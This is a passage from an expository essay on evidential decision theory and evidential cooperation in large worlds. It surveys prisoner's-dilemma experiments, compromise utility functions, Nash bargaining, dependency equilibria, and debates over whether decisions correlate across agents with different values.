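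The prisoner's dilemma provides a more direct test. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) found that many people defect when they know the other player's choice, whichever it is, but cooperate when they do not know it. The cooperation rates usually cited are 3 percent when the other player is known to have defected, 16 percent when the other is known to have cooperated, and 37 percent when the choice is unknown. If people simply weighed the two possibilities, the third rate should lie between the first two.

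Evidential reasoning would explain the pattern, because the evidential reason to cooperate disappears once a player knows what the other player did. The 16 percent who cooperated when they knew the other player had cooperated must have had some other motive, such as fairness.

### Other explanations

Shafir and Tversky interpret the result as a failure to think through each possibility, and they interpret behaviour in Newcomb's problem similarly. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992) supports this interpretation by showing that people stopped making inconsistent choices once they were made aware of what they would prefer under each outcome. Such a reminder should not sway a convinced evidential decision theorist, who already knows that they would defect after learning the other player's move and cooperates anyway. If the reminder also leads cooperators in the prisoner's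 dilemma to defect, many of them were probably not reasoning evidentially.

Wishful thinking is a plausible explanation for the cold-water result. By the logic of the tickle defence, students who knew they were keeping an arm in the water to get a good sign should have realised that the sign no longer meant much. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) proposed that people can fool themselves like this only when the situation is imprecise enough for them to regard a deliberate action as something they just observe about themselves. They tested this in four further experiments, in which people tracked dots, and concluded that self-deception does require vagueness. Evidential decision theory does not recommend self-deception, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether people would follow the theory when they are not deceiving themselves.

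The voting result is harder to dismiss in this way, because like-minded voters may really be going through the same deliberation. But projection could produce a similar result. People often assume that others are like themselves, so those who intend to vote or cooperate will expect more others to do the same. A match between people's choices and forecasts therefore does not show that the forecasts influenced the choices. A better experiment would vary how similar to themselves players believe their partners are, while keeping the overall level of cooperation they expect constant.

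Hofstadter's game, in which 14 of 20 players defected, was an informal test of the same question. With its payoffs, a player who initially gave each of the others a 30 percent chance of cooperating would need an r above 0.39 to have an evidential reason to cooperate. A single game cannot show whether anyone's r was that high, because correlation appears in how much the share of cooperators varies between groups. If 30 percent of people cooperate on average and choose independently, the share in groups of 20 should have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With an r of 0.39, the standard deviation would be about 30 points. Even a spread that wide could come from tastes the players already knew they had.

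## A compromise with a distribution of values

In evidential cooperation in large worlds, an agent helps distant strangers while knowing, at best, the distribution of their types. For example, an agent that cares mainly about reducing suffering might believe that three quarters of distant civilisations do too, and that the rest care mainly about art. It has to assume that it can estimate this distribution, and that its decisions correlate with those of agents whose values differ from its own. Both assumptions are disputed, but an agent that accepts them must still work out how much to help each type.

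### Help that need not be returned

Oesterheld starts with a simple case. Suppose n agents have different values and perfectly correlated decisions. Each can either produce a benefit b_own for its own values, or a benefit b_other for each of k agents drawn at random from the group. If one agent helps, they all do. Each agent then has a k/n chance of benefiting from each of the n decisions, so it should expect n × (k/n) × b_other in total. An evidential decision theorist therefore helps whenever

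k·b_other > b_own

The size of the group cancels out, and outsiders who never cooperate make no difference. If k is 1, the agent gives its own values no priority, and would give up 100 units of benefit to its own values to create 101 units for a stranger's values.

This calculation assumes that the help goes only to other cooperators. If cooperators make up a third of the recipients, each agent can expect only a third as much in return, so k·b_other must be more than three times b_own.

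An agent can gain from cooperation even when those it helps cannot help it in return. Suppose there are three civilisations, A, B and C, where A can benefit only B's values, B only C's, and C only A's. Each can give up 1 unit to create 3 for the civilisation it helps. No two of them could strike a bargain, but if all three help, each gains a net 2 units. A's decision is evidence about what C will do, so A has an evidential reason to help B even though B can never repay it. Oesterheld concludes that agents should help cooperators who cannot help them.

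### One utility function for everyone

In less symmetrical cases, Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximise the same compromise utility function, u*. He assumes only that if every cooperator likes one gamble at least as much as another, u* should rank it at least as high. By a version of a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, u* must then be equivalent to a weighted sum of the cooperators' own utility functions:

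u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

where no weight λ is negative.

Agents who weight their own values more heavily miss out on some trades. Suppose two agents can each create either 10 units for their own values or 11 for the other's. If both give their own values 20 percent more weight, both choose the 10, when each could have had 11. Treutlein proved a general version of this result for utilities that are sums of what each agent contributes. If all agents use the same positive weights, the outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. If any two agents use different weights, and the sets of payoffs that agents can produce have smooth boundaries, it is not.

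The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights have no clear meaning, because multiplying a utility function by 100 changes its weight in the sum without changing the preferences it represents. One remedy is to rescale every function to run from 0 to 1. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire who compromised with a beggar on these terms would spend half her resources on the beggar's wishes and get little back. Another remedy is to give every function the same variance. In Treutlein's counterexample, one agent can give up 1 unit to spare another a loss of 3, and the other has nothing useful to offer in return. With equal variances, the compromise requires the first agent to make the sacrifice, but an agent that expects to lose from a compromise has no evidential reason to join it.

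Oesterheld himself suggests choosing weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise. He leaves open what to measure the gain against, and whether value systems with more resources behind them should gain more.

The right weights can also depend on what the agents know. In another of his examples, one agent likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each will get two buttons, one that sends it a cake and one that sends the other agent 20 percent more cake, but can press only one of them. All the cake comes from a machine that makes a single flavour, and the agents don't yet know which. If both flavours are equally likely and the agents agree to send all the cake to whoever likes it more, each expects 2.2 units of utility, compared with 1.5 if both keep their own. Once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the agent who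 prefers strawberry would rather back out. As with the postal worker's forecast, agents do better if they commit before they get the information.

### Rules of thumb

Nobody can compute such a function in practice. In 2018 Lukas Gloor argued in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, that consulting a detailed model for every decision would be "much too noisy and effortful". He recommends simple rules that approximate it, such as helping other cooperators' values when this requires little sacrifice and not harming them for small gains. Oesterheld lists similar rules, including that neither side should put resources into an issue on which cooperators are evenly split. For example, charities for and against gun control could each move equal amounts from their budgets to a cause they both support.

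A simple rule can favour the person who picks it. Suppose someone whose priorities are widely shared adopts the rule "support whatever most value systems support". If everybody followed it, rare or hard-to-benefit values would get nothing. People who hold those values have no reason to adopt the rule, so its appeal to the majority is poor evidence that they will. Gloor calls this mistake "superrationalizing", in which people are actually guided by a different rule from the one they think they are following. He proposes looking for rules that would benefit all value systems equally if everyone followed them carefully. This includes watching for unusual chances to help a neglected value system, and sometimes choosing one at random to learn about.

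Gloor would include only the value systems found on Earth. This may leave out most possible partners, but each new participant further divides everyone's attention. In his view, the gains come from shared priorities and from differences in what agents are good at, not from the number of participants. He also thinks people are best placed to promote values they already understand. He calls his proposals highly speculative and is not convinced that the idea should change what people do.

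### Treutlein's model

Treutlein's model lets us calculate when a compromise is worthwhile. It assumes n universes, each with one civilisation, which counts as one agent of some type t. All agents know n and share the same prior distribution over types. Each agent then updates on its own type, which gives it a probability p(t′ | t) that any given other agent has type t′.

Two assumptions turn this into an aggregate model. Under anonymity, beliefs, payoffs and strategies depend on agents' types and not on which universe they are in. Under additive separability, an agent's utility is the sum of separate contributions from each universe. If α is a strategy that specifies an action for every type, the expected utility of an agent of type t is

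EU_t(α) = u_{t,t}(α_t) + (n − 1) Σ_{t′} p(t′ | t) u_{t′,t}(α_{t′})

Here u_{t′,t}(α_{t′}) is the value that an agent of type t′ creates for an agent of type t. The first term is what the agent does locally for its own values, and the rest is what it expects from all other agents. The sum is over types instead of n individual agents.

In one of Treutlein's examples, two types are equally common, and every agent can produce either 3 units for its own type's values or 2 units for each type's. Suppose all agents make the same choice. With one other agent, cooperating yields 2 + 2 = 4 units for the agent's values, and defecting yields 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5. With ten others, cooperating yields 22 and defecting 18. Cooperating is better in the larger group because the agent's own output is a smaller share of the total.

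When n is very large, the first term is negligible. A compromise then benefits type t if

Σ_{t′≠t} p(t′ | t) × (gain from each agent of type t′) ≥ p(t | t) × (loss from each agent of type t)

The right-hand side is needed because an agent that compromises should expect others with its values to do the same, and it cares about what they would otherwise have produced. In the example, each agent of the other type provides a gain of 2, and each agent of the same type a loss of 1. If p is the chance that another agent is of the other type, the compromise is worthwhile when 2p ≥ 1 − p, which means p is at least one third. An agent that believed three quarters of civilisations shared its values should turn the compromise down, because p would be only one quarter.

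The calculation can leave out agents who don't reason evidentially. Treutlein found that in a large population, only the relative numbers of cooperators of each type matter. If half the agents of each type cooperate, the condition is the same as if they all did. But if an agent thinks a quarter of others are of the other type, and only a third of those cooperate while everyone of its own type does, the effective p falls from 25 to 10 percent.

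### Choosing one outcome

Many compromises may satisfy the condition for every type. To select one, Treutlein favours the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises

Π_t (x_t − d_t)^{p(t)}

where x_t is type t's expected utility under the compromise, d_t is its expected utility without one (the disagreement point), and p(t) is the type's prior probability. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten derived these weights for two-player games. They ensure that relabelling one type as two identical types doesn't change the outcome.

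Treutlein thinks this solution could serve as a focal point because of the axioms behind it. When the players are known and have equal weights, it is the only solution that meets four conditions:

- It is Pareto optimal.
- It doesn't depend on how one scales the utility functions.
- It doesn't depend on how one numbers the players.
- If some players' payoffs were fixed and the rest renegotiated, they would reach the same result.

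Treutlein also found, in his searches, more than ten times as many papers on the Nash bargaining solution as on its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. He concedes that this may be because Nash is famous and his solution came first. He also concedes that his own argument rests on psychological plausibility, and he has no proof that someone who looks for plausible axioms should expect distant agents to find the same ones.

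Even if all agents agree on the payoffs, they may not know which actions to take. Suppose two agents can transfer utility one for one, and the solution gives each of them 1 unit. Many pairs of actions would produce this, but the agents may choose actions from different pairs. If one creates 2 units for itself and −1 for the other, while the other creates half a unit for each, the totals are 2.5 and −0.5. Treutlein proved that each agent's part in the solution is unique if utilities are additively separable and the set of possible payoffs is strictly convex, which roughly means that its boundary has no straight sections. Diminishing returns usually ensure this.

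### Dependency equilibria

A compromise must also be one that evidential decision theorists would carry out. We can't use Nash equilibrium to test this, because it holds the others' actions fixed. In Treutlein's additively separable model, the only Nash equilibrium is for every type to pursue its own values.

Treutlein instead extends the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, a joint probability distribution over everyone's actions. For each agent, any action with positive probability must have at least as high an expected utility, given that the agent takes it, as any other action. Conditioning on an action with zero probability is undefined, so the definition uses a sequence of distributions that give every action positive probability and converge to the equilibrium.

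With Hofstadter's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, suppose there is a 99 percent chance that both players cooperate and a 1 percent chance that both defect. A player should expect $3 given that it cooperates and $1 given that it defects. These expectations stay the same as the 99 percent rises towards 100, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection is also one, because every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. If the players' actions have to be independent in every probability distribution in the sequence approaching the limit, only Nash equilibria remain.

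Treutlein's main result here generalises a theorem of Spohn's. A strategy is a dependency equilibrium if it gives every type at least as much expected utility as some Bayesian Nash equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium for agents who are uncertain about each other's types). The proof constructs beliefs under which an agent that follows the strategy expects the others to follow it, and an agent that deviates expects them to fall back on the Nash equilibrium, so nobody gains by deviating. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after similar ones for repeated games.

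The theorem rules out very little. Suppose that two types are equally common, and that each agent can give up any amount up to 1 unit to create three times as much for the other type. Nobody gives anything in the Nash equilibrium. All of the following are dependency equilibria, with gains calculated for one agent of each type:

| Type 1 gives | Type 2 gives | Type 1 gains | Type 2 gains |
|---|---|---|---|
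| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 2.67 |
| 0.33 | 1 | 2.67 | 0 |

Each outcome is rational given suitable beliefs, but the theorem gives an agent no reason to hold one set of beliefs rather than another. Here the agent needs to know what the others would do for each amount it might contribute, whereas in the public goods game a single number, r, was enough to settle the choice.

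### The double decrease

The gains from compromise can shrink quickly when agents expect most others to share their values. Treutlein illustrates this with two types of equal prior probability. Each agent has one unit of resources, and spending a share s of it on a value system yields √s units of value. Each believes that any given agent elsewhere is of the opposite type with probability p. The population is so large that an agent's own universe is negligible.

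Without a compromise, an agent expects 1 − p units of value from each other agent, because only those who share its values produce anything it wants. The Nash bargaining solution has every agent spend a share p²/(p² + (1 − p)²) of its resources on the other type's values. Expected utility rises to √(p² + (1 − p)²), a relative gain of

√(1 + (p/(1 − p))²) − 1

When p is small, the gain is roughly p²/2, so halving p cuts it to about a quarter. This is because an agent expects half as many others to be able to help it, and each of them makes the same calculation and gives less. Stuart Armstrong, who had modelled acausal trade in 2017, called this a "double decrease".

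The effect is weaker when returns diminish faster. If value rises with the logarithm of resources, each agent spends a share p on the other type under the solution, instead of close to p². The table compares the two cases using Treutlein's formulas. In the logarithmic case, each agent has either 100 or a billion units of resources.

| p | Share given, square root | Gain | Share given, logarithm | Gain with 100 units | Gain with a billion units |
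|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 3% | 9% |

With a billion units, a tenth of an agent's resources produces almost as much value for the other type as all of them would. An agent therefore gets nearly full value from each helper it expects, and its total gain is roughly proportional to the number of helpers. Eric Drexler has used the word "Paretotopia" for a future like this, in which reaching a deal matters far more than getting a larger share of it. The logarithmic percentages depend on where utility is set to zero, which in this model is at one unit of resources.

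So an agent that expects 90 percent of its fellow cooperators to share its values could gain almost nothing or nearly a tenth, depending on how fast returns diminish. If it faces the all-or-nothing choice in the earlier example, it should not compromise.

### Values that do not add up across worlds

The sum over types works only if each universe contributes separately to an agent's utility, as it does for someone who wants as much total happiness as possible. It doesn't work for someone who cares about average happiness across all universes, or who wants some work of art to exist at least once and places no value on a second copy. For such an agent, the value of one civilisation's contribution depends on what all the others do, so no fixed number can represent it in the formula.

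Oesterheld adapts a puzzle of Hofstadter's to show the difficulty. Twenty people may each send a telegram. If exactly five do, those five receive $1 billion each, and otherwise nobody gets anything. A compromise utility function determines only that exactly five people should send one, not which five. Twenty similar people can do no better than each sending a telegram with a probability of one quarter, which succeeds about 20 percent of the time.

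Having too many types causes a different problem. The agent could ignore its own universe because it expected many other agents of each type. Treutlein points out that if there are as many types as agents, the expected number of agents of any one type may stay small however large the population is. The situation may then be more like a game with few players.

### Agents with different priors

Treutlein calls the assumption of a common prior unrealistic and says relaxing it could reduce the gains or break the analysis completely. One reason is that the prior determines the weights in the Nash bargaining solution, so agents with different priors will calculate different compromises.

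A variant of the square-root example suggests that this need not involve a large loss. Suppose that three quarters of agents are of type 1 and one quarter are of type 2, and that all agents expect these proportions whatever their own type.

| | Type 1's utility | Type 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Everyone weights the types 3 to 1 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Everyone weights them equally | 0.88 | 0.48 |
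| Type 1 uses 3 to 1, type 2 uses equal weights | 0.91 | 0.41 |

Treutlein gives the first two rows, and the others follow from the same model. In the last row, the types disagree about the weights, but both still gain nearly as much as they could. Disagreement about who exists is more serious, because a type that gives the other type a probability of zero expects to gain nothing from it and will not compromise, however common the other type really is.

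### What would happen without a compromise

The Nash bargaining solution measures gains from a disagreement point, which is the outcome if talks fail. Agents who never bargain have no talks that could fail, so their disagreement point has to be chosen some other way. The obvious choice is the Nash equilibrium, in which everyone pursues their own values. In 1953, Nash proposed a different one, in which each player chooses what it would do if talks failed, with the aim of improving its share of the final deal.

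Measuring gains from the Nash equilibrium can lead to a very different result than measuring them from a threat. In one of Treutlein's two-player games, both players get 3 in the equilibrium, but the second player can threaten an action that would lower its own payoff by 1 and the first player's by 6. The bargaining solution gives both players 4 when measured from the equilibrium, but gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75 when measured from the threat. The first player then does worse than without a compromise, yet Treutlein proved that outcomes of this kind are dependency equilibria too. He suspects that threats matter even less here than in ordinary bargaining, where rational agents arguably should not give in to them, but he leaves the question open.

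### Coalitions that do better alone

Some of the agents could also form a coalition, compromising among themselves and leaving out the rest. An outcome is in the core if no coalition can guarantee every member more than they get from that outcome. What a coalition can guarantee depends on how the agents outside it respond.

Treutlein gives an example in which the Nash bargaining solution is not in the core. Three agents can each produce 3 units for their own values. Agents 1 and 2 can instead each produce 2.5 units for each of them, or 2 for each of the three agents. Agent 3's only alternative is to produce half a unit for each of the others. The Nash bargaining solution gives agents 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and agent 3 about 5.67, although agent 3 has the least to offer. If agents 1 and 2 cooperated only with each other, they would get 5 each and agent 3 would get 3, an outcome that is in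 the core.

In another example, no outcome is stable. Agents 1 and 2 can each pursue a private goal, which yields 5 for that agent and, as a side effect, 5 for agent 3. They can instead pursue a shared goal, which yields 4 for each of them and nothing for agent 3, or a wider compromise, which yields 3 for each of them and 6 for agent 3. Agent 3 always produces 5 for itself.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
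|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pursues their own goals | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Agents 1 and 2 pursue their shared goal | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| All three compromise | 6 | 6 | 17 |

Agents 1 and 2 will each accept no less than 8. If agent 3 expects them to go back to their private goals when talks fail, it will accept no less than 15, and no outcome will satisfy all three.

Treutlein proved that a stable outcome always exists if utilities are additively separable and the coalition makes a different assumption about outsiders. It must expect each outsider to do the least for it that the outsider would do alone or as part of any group's Pareto-optimal compromise. This rules out pure threats but allows outsiders to form their own coalitions. In the example, agent 3 could then count on only 5, and the outcome with 8, 8 and 5 is stable.

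He suggests using these guaranteed payoffs as the disagreement point. Some stable outcome then gives everyone at least that much, but the Nash bargaining solution need not be that outcome. In the game where agent 3 has little to offer, the guaranteed payoffs are 3 each, the same as in the Nash equilibrium, so the solution is still the unstable one.

Stability also conflicts with Oesterheld's advice to help cooperators who cannot return the help. In the circle of A, B and C, each agent helps another, and leaving one out would end the benefits for all. But agent 3 contributes so little that agents 1 and 2 do better without it. Suppose the three agents had to commit before learning which position they would occupy, with each position equally likely and utilities comparable. They would choose to include agent 3, because each would expect 4.78 units from the full compromise and 4.33 if agents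 1 and 2 were going to leave agent 3 out. An agent that already knows it is agent 1 can get 5 by leaving agent 3 out, so it would include agent 3 only if it acted as though it had made that commitment.

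## Whether decisions correlate across different values

A compromise between value systems is worth joining only if an agent that joins should expect agents with other values to join too. In the public goods game, everyone wanted money, so one correlation was enough to decide whether to cooperate. When values differ, an agent needs at least two: r_own, its average correlation with agents who share its values, and r_other, its average correlation with agents who do not. A higher r_other favors joining because the compromise brings help from agents with other values, while a higher r_own counts against it because, as in Treutlein's model, the compromise also diverts agents who share the agent's values from pursuing them.

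### A million agents and two correlations

In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred (2024) describe a million agents, 10,000 of whom share one agent's values. This agent is indifferent to what the other 990,000 want. Each agent can defect, which produces $1 worth of what it values, or cooperate, which produces $3 worth spread evenly over all million agents' values. The agent's choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.002 if that agent shares its values and by 0.001 if not. Nguyen and Aldred call this acausal influence, and it plays the role of r for an evidential decision theorist.

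| Expected value for the agent's values | If it defects | If it cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| From its own choice | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| From the 9,999 others who share its values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| From the 990,000 with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | $21.00 | $30.33 |

The agent should therefore cooperate. Agents with other values provide almost all of what it gains by cooperating, while its gains from defecting come almost entirely from agents that share its values.

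The example makes most sense if the 990,000 are divided, say into 99 value systems of 10,000 agents each. If they all wanted the same thing, each would get back $2.97 of the $3 it shared out. They would cooperate for purely causal reasons, and the agent could infer nothing about their choices from its own.

An agent would need more than the average correlation to decide whether to cooperate. In the example, the average over all other agents is about 0.00101. If r_own were 0.01 and the average stayed the same, r_other would have to fall to about 0.00092. Cooperating would still yield $30, because cooperators help every value system equally, whichever agents they are. Defecting would now yield $101, because many more of the agents who defect along with this one would share its values.

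### The break-even ratio

Nguyen and Aldred refer to a critical ratio between the two correlations without giving a figure, but one follows from their model. Let f be the share of the population with the agent's values, and b the value a cooperator creates by giving up $1 for its own. In a large population, the agent's own contribution is negligible, and it should cooperate if

b[f·r_own + (1 − f)r_other] > r_own

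which, as long as bf is below 1, means that

r_own/r_other < b(1 − f)/(1 − bf)

If b is 3 and f is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 3.06. The agent should cooperate unless its choice is more than about three times as strongly correlated with agents who share its values as with agents who don't. This break-even ratio rises with the gains from cooperation, and would be 11 if cooperators created $10 instead of $3.

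Multiplying both correlations by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. In the original public goods game, r had to be above one third because a selfish agent gains nothing from the dollars that others keep. Here the agent cares about its values being promoted, no matter who promotes them, so a weak correlation reduces the returns to both defecting and cooperating.

| r_own | r_other | Defecting yields | Cooperating yields |
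|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | $2,001 | $3,030 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | $201 | $303 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | $21 | $30 |
| 0.0002 | 0.0001 | $3.00 | $3.06 |
| 0.00002 | 0.00001 | $1.20 | $0.33 |

The advice changes only in the last row, where the correlations are so weak that the dollar the agent itself produces outweighs everything else. With a billion agents in the same proportions, cooperating would be better even at these correlations, yielding $303 compared with $201 for defecting.

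The three-to-one figure is much less general than the point about scaling, because it depends on how a compromise divides help among value systems. In Nguyen and Aldred's model, each value system gets help in proportion to the number of agents who hold it. In Treutlein's example with two types, an agent can produce 3 units for its own type or 2 for each type, regardless of how common each type is. The same reasoning gives a break-even ratio of 2(1 − f)/f for that example.

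| Share with the agent's values | Break-even ratio, Nguyen and Aldred | Break-even ratio, Treutlein's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1 | 198 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 18 |
| 25% | 9 | 6 |
| 50% | No limit | 2 |
| 75% | No limit | 0.67 |

Nguyen and Aldred mention that sharing one's values with more agents makes cooperation easier to justify in one model and harder in the other. An agent with rare values can justify cooperating despite a very lopsided correlation if it receives the full benefit of every cooperator's help, but not if it receives only 1 percent of that benefit.

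### Correlation concentrated among the like-minded

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks the real ratio is probably high. His *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly "much more correlated with those who share their values" than with others. He applies this to humans and early AI systems, and probably to superintelligences too. The Center lists the post under December 2025, but a critic had already cited it by then, with the dates 2023 and 2024. DiGiovanni has since said that his argument "basically holds up".

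An invented example, separate from DiGiovanni's model, shows one way values could matter this much even though every agent faces the same question of whether to compromise. Suppose that an agent compromises only if it concludes both that correlation is a reason to act at all and that a compromise would serve its particular values. Before it starts to think, it gives each conclusion a 50 percent chance, independently of the other. All the agents answer the first, general question alike, but only those with the same values answer the second alike.

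| What the agent has already concluded | r_own | r_other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1/3 | 3 |
| A compromise would serve its values | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Correlation is a reason to act | 1 | 0 | No limit |

With Nguyen and Aldred's payoffs, the agent should cooperate in the first two cases, though only narrowly in the first, and defect in the third. In the third case, the agent has already accepted the general argument and only has to decide whether a compromise suits its own values. That decision gives it no evidence about what agents with other values will do. This is the tickle defence again, since an agent already convinced by the case for evidential cooperation may have already finished the reasoning it shares with strangers.

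The example doesn't show how common the third case is. It would be rare if agents with different values had much the same reasons for and against compromising, because their answers to the second question would then correlate too.

### Common origin

In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Jim Buhler (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He accepts that, in theory, everyone should practise evidential cooperation, but he doubts that a human could ever learn enough about the values of correlated agents to act differently as a result. He wrote the piece in 2023 and warns that it may not reflect his current views.

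He argues that when two agents' decisions are correlated, the most likely reason is a shared origin, such as genes, experiences or a design. Whatever makes them decide alike has probably also shaped their values. So the agents whose decisions correlate with a given person's tend to have values closer to that person's than a representative sample of all the agents willing to cooperate in this way would.

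Buhler supports the first premise by imagining that Alice plays a prisoner's dilemma after lunch. Her opponent could be herself before lunch, or a random agent from elsewhere in the multiverse who accepts the same theory of cooperation but shares no history with her. Buhler expects readers to bet heavily that her decision correlates with her earlier self's. He compares this to biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike probably share an ancestor, because convergent evolution is much less likely to produce such a close match.

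The lunch example shows that r can be far higher for a near-copy than for a stranger. It doesn't show that r_own is far higher than r_other, because r_own is an average over everyone who shares Alice's values, including agents on other worlds who arrived at them independently. If Alice mainly wants to reduce suffering, many of these agents may have nothing else in common with her.

Still, a few near-copies can be enough to make defecting the better choice. In Nguyen and Aldred's example, suppose that 1 percent of those who share the agent's values are near-copies with a correlation of 0.5, and that the agent's correlation with everyone else is 0.001, whatever their values. Then r_own is 0.006, six times r_other, and the agent should defect. The ratio passes 3 when the near-copies are only about 0.4 percent of those who share its values.

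The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics implies that some branches contain people almost identical to us. Nguyen and Aldred observe that these people's decisions would correlate strongly with ours, but that they would already want much the same things as we do. They also suggest that a superintelligence with unfamiliar values might be the partner most able to help, but that its decisions might barely correlate with ours.

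### Fragility

Buhler also argues that correlation between decisions breaks easily. For two agents' decisions to correlate, he says, they must have compatible decision theories, process evidence in similar ways, and have seen compatible evidence, and he thinks people underestimate how rarely all of this happens. Someone might respond differently to the same fact depending on their mood or on who told them. Buhler says that on an ambitious day he would look for the conditions under which another player's choice correlates with his and calculate what to do, but on another day he would judge this not worth the time and would defect. He concludes that even a slightly different version of himself might not decide as he does.

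If this is right, it weakens his argument from common origin. Fragility that makes Buhler decide differently from his near-copies lowers r_own as well as r_other, and in a large population only the ratio matters. Fragility therefore counts against cooperation only if it reduces correlation more between agents with different values than between agents with the same values. It may do so, since agents from different worlds have more ways to diverge, but the examples of moods and messengers don't establish this.

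Buhler treats correlation as all or nothing for simplicity, so he reads fragility as a reason to think it is absent. But a small chance of a link with each stranger can add up to many links across a large population. A companion FAQ to Nguyen and Aldred's article, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), uses an example from Oesterheld to illustrate this. If each ball drawn from a box of a million has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. If the links were not independent, so that the agent was probably correlated with nobody and possibly with everyone, the expected totals would be the same, but cooperating would be a gamble on a small chance, which a cautious agent might not want to take.

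Fragility creates a further difficulty, the one Buhler stresses most. If tiny differences determine who is correlated with whom, an agent has little hope of working out what its partners want, even if there are many of them.

### Whether good reasoning converges

Nguyen and Aldred reply to such worries by arguing that agents' ways of reasoning should converge. If there is one objectively correct way to reason, good reasoners should approach it. If there isn't, successful agents should still tend to resemble one another, because some ways of reasoning work better than others. Either way, they expect that some fraction of agents will reason in a way that leads them to cooperate with a copy of themselves, and that some of these agents will discover something close to evidential cooperation. They acknowledge that others contest this.

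The argument doesn't require most agents to converge. If only one in a thousand did, regardless of its values, both correlations would shrink by the same factor and their ratio would stay the same. Philosophers' long disagreement over Newcomb's problem is therefore not a decisive objection, although it shows that capable people can study the same arguments for decades without agreeing.

But agents might converge on the same logic, probability theory and even decision theory, and still disagree about whether a particular compromise serves their values. In the two-step example, these agents have converged only on the general conclusion, so the ratio depends on what the agent has yet to decide. An agent that trusts strongly in convergence might also have a low r, however reliably the others cooperate. If it is sure that good reasoners cooperate and then finds itself defecting, it might infer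 that it has reasoned badly rather than that the others will defect too.

The FAQ considers a middle position, in which decision processes fall into several clusters and agents' decisions correlate only with those of others in their cluster. It expresses the hope that the values in a cluster would still roughly represent those of some larger group, such as all civilisations that evolved. Buhler's argument is a reason to expect the opposite. Clusters could include agents with different values if they were based on shared methods of reasoning, but probably not if they were based on shared ancestry.

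### Deciding on a general policy

Another reply is that whether agents face the same decision depends on how they describe it. Distant agents have different options, and none is labelled "cooperate". Nguyen and Aldred use a circle like that of A, B and C, in which each agent can help only the next, but each has a different way to help, such as clapping her hands or whirring her antenna. If each describes her choice as "keep or give", all three face the same decision.

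They propose that agents treat evidential cooperation in the same way, as one abstract decision about whether to act cooperatively from then on. The actions that follow from this commitment can differ from world to world, with each agent furthering the cooperators' compromise utility function by whatever means it has. According to the FAQ, this works if the commitment is natural enough to occur to many different agents, if agents are able to make it, and if they are in reasonably similar situations when they do. Its authors are optimistic about all three conditions, but they mention an argument in unpublished work that differences between agents' options are severe enough to make the whole idea irrelevant.

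Under the policy-level reply, agents in the two-step example should decide while the general question is still open. A commentator on the FAQ doubts that humans can do this, because intending to help other values does not ensure that one's future self will do it. That future self will face a specific act that is good for many value systems but worse for his own, and he will know how he came to be considering it. The commentator thinks the future self's choice would then be evidence about others in that specific situation, not about who made the general commitment. People could try to bind themselves more crudely, for example by joining communities with different values. But the more specific the method, the fewer distant agents face a similar decision, and the method might permanently change a person's values because of an argument they later reject.

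This objection is strongest against agents who, like most people, can't bind themselves. An agent that could make a lasting commitment would escape it by doing so before settling the general question. Another commentator raises a problem that would remain even then. The correlation has to hold after an agent has reasoned about it, but two similar agents may become different precisely because one of them takes up evidential cooperation.

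Finding a shared policy also requires more information than the two correlations. Lukas Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* (2023) describes a joint policy that would benefit every participant according to that participant's own values and divide the gains fairly. To find this policy, an agent has to estimate how much influence other agents think they have on that agent and on each other.

### Which premises anyone could measure

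Several of these premises are empirical. Researchers could study whether people with similar backgrounds decide more alike, and how far the same backgrounds shape their values. For example, they could give different groups different arguments, then ask supporters of different charities to choose between $1 for their own charity and $3 split among all the charities. They could then see whether an argument shifts the choices of all the charities' supporters in the same direction. If it did, that would be some evidence that reasoning about compromise is similar across different values, at least among humans.

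Such an experiment would measure how often choices match, which can overstate r. The experimenters would also need to measure how much of the match remained once participants knew their own inclinations and had heard the arguments.

Buhler's two premises are hard to separate in people, whose origins and values are linked. AI systems might allow a cleaner test. In a comment on the FAQ, Nguyen suggests using benchmarks to study how such systems' views on decision theory change under different conditions. Researchers could also train copies of one system to hold different values, and separately built systems to hold the same values, then compare how well their choices match. All of these systems would still have learned from human writing, so the results would be weak evidence about minds that evolved elsewhere, and no one can currently test whether those minds converge.

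Other premises are not empirical. No experiment could show whether an agent should treat its choice as a specific act or as a general policy, because both descriptions fit the same behaviour. The answer depends on which correlations an agent may count, and evidential decision theorists disagree about this.

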